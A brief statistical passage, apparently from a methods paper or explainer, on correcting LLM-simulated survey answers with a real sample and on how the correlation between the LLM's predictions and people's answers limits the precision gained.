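The first term is the average of $N$ simulated answers. The second corrects this average by comparing each of $n$ real people's answers, $y_j$, with the LLM's prediction, $\hat{y}_j$. If those people are a random sample of the group, the LLM's errors don't bias the result.

The gain from adding simulated answers depends on how well the LLM predicts differences between individuals. Even with unlimited simulated answers and the best possible weighting, an estimate from $n$ people is at most as precise as one from $n/(1-r^2)$ people without simulated answers, where $r$ is the correlation between the people's answers and the LLM's predictions. With a correlation of 0.5, nine doctors give at most the precision of 12. A single "doctor" persona predicts the same answer for every doctor who reads a given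 explanation, so $r$ is zero for that explanation and adding simulated doctors does not make the estimate more precise.
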